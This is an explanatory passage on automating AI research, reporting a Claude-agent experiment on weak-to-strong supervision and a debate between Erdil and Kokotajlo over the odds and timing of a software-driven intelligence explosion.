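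AI research is only partly checkable in this sense, however. A small experiment gives a quick answer, but the answer may not hold for a large model, and finding out can take a lot of computing power. For example, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

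In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether better software alone could drive an explosion. In this scenario, AI systems with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data would keep finding ways to use that computing power more efficiently, improving efficiency by many factors of ten. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo thinks AI research itself is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. In terms of the earlier example, they disagree about whether $w$ is below 2 when computing power stays fixed, and for how many generations it would stay there. METR's estimate can't settle this, because it covers only about one doubling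 of pace, during a period when Anthropic's computing power was also growing.
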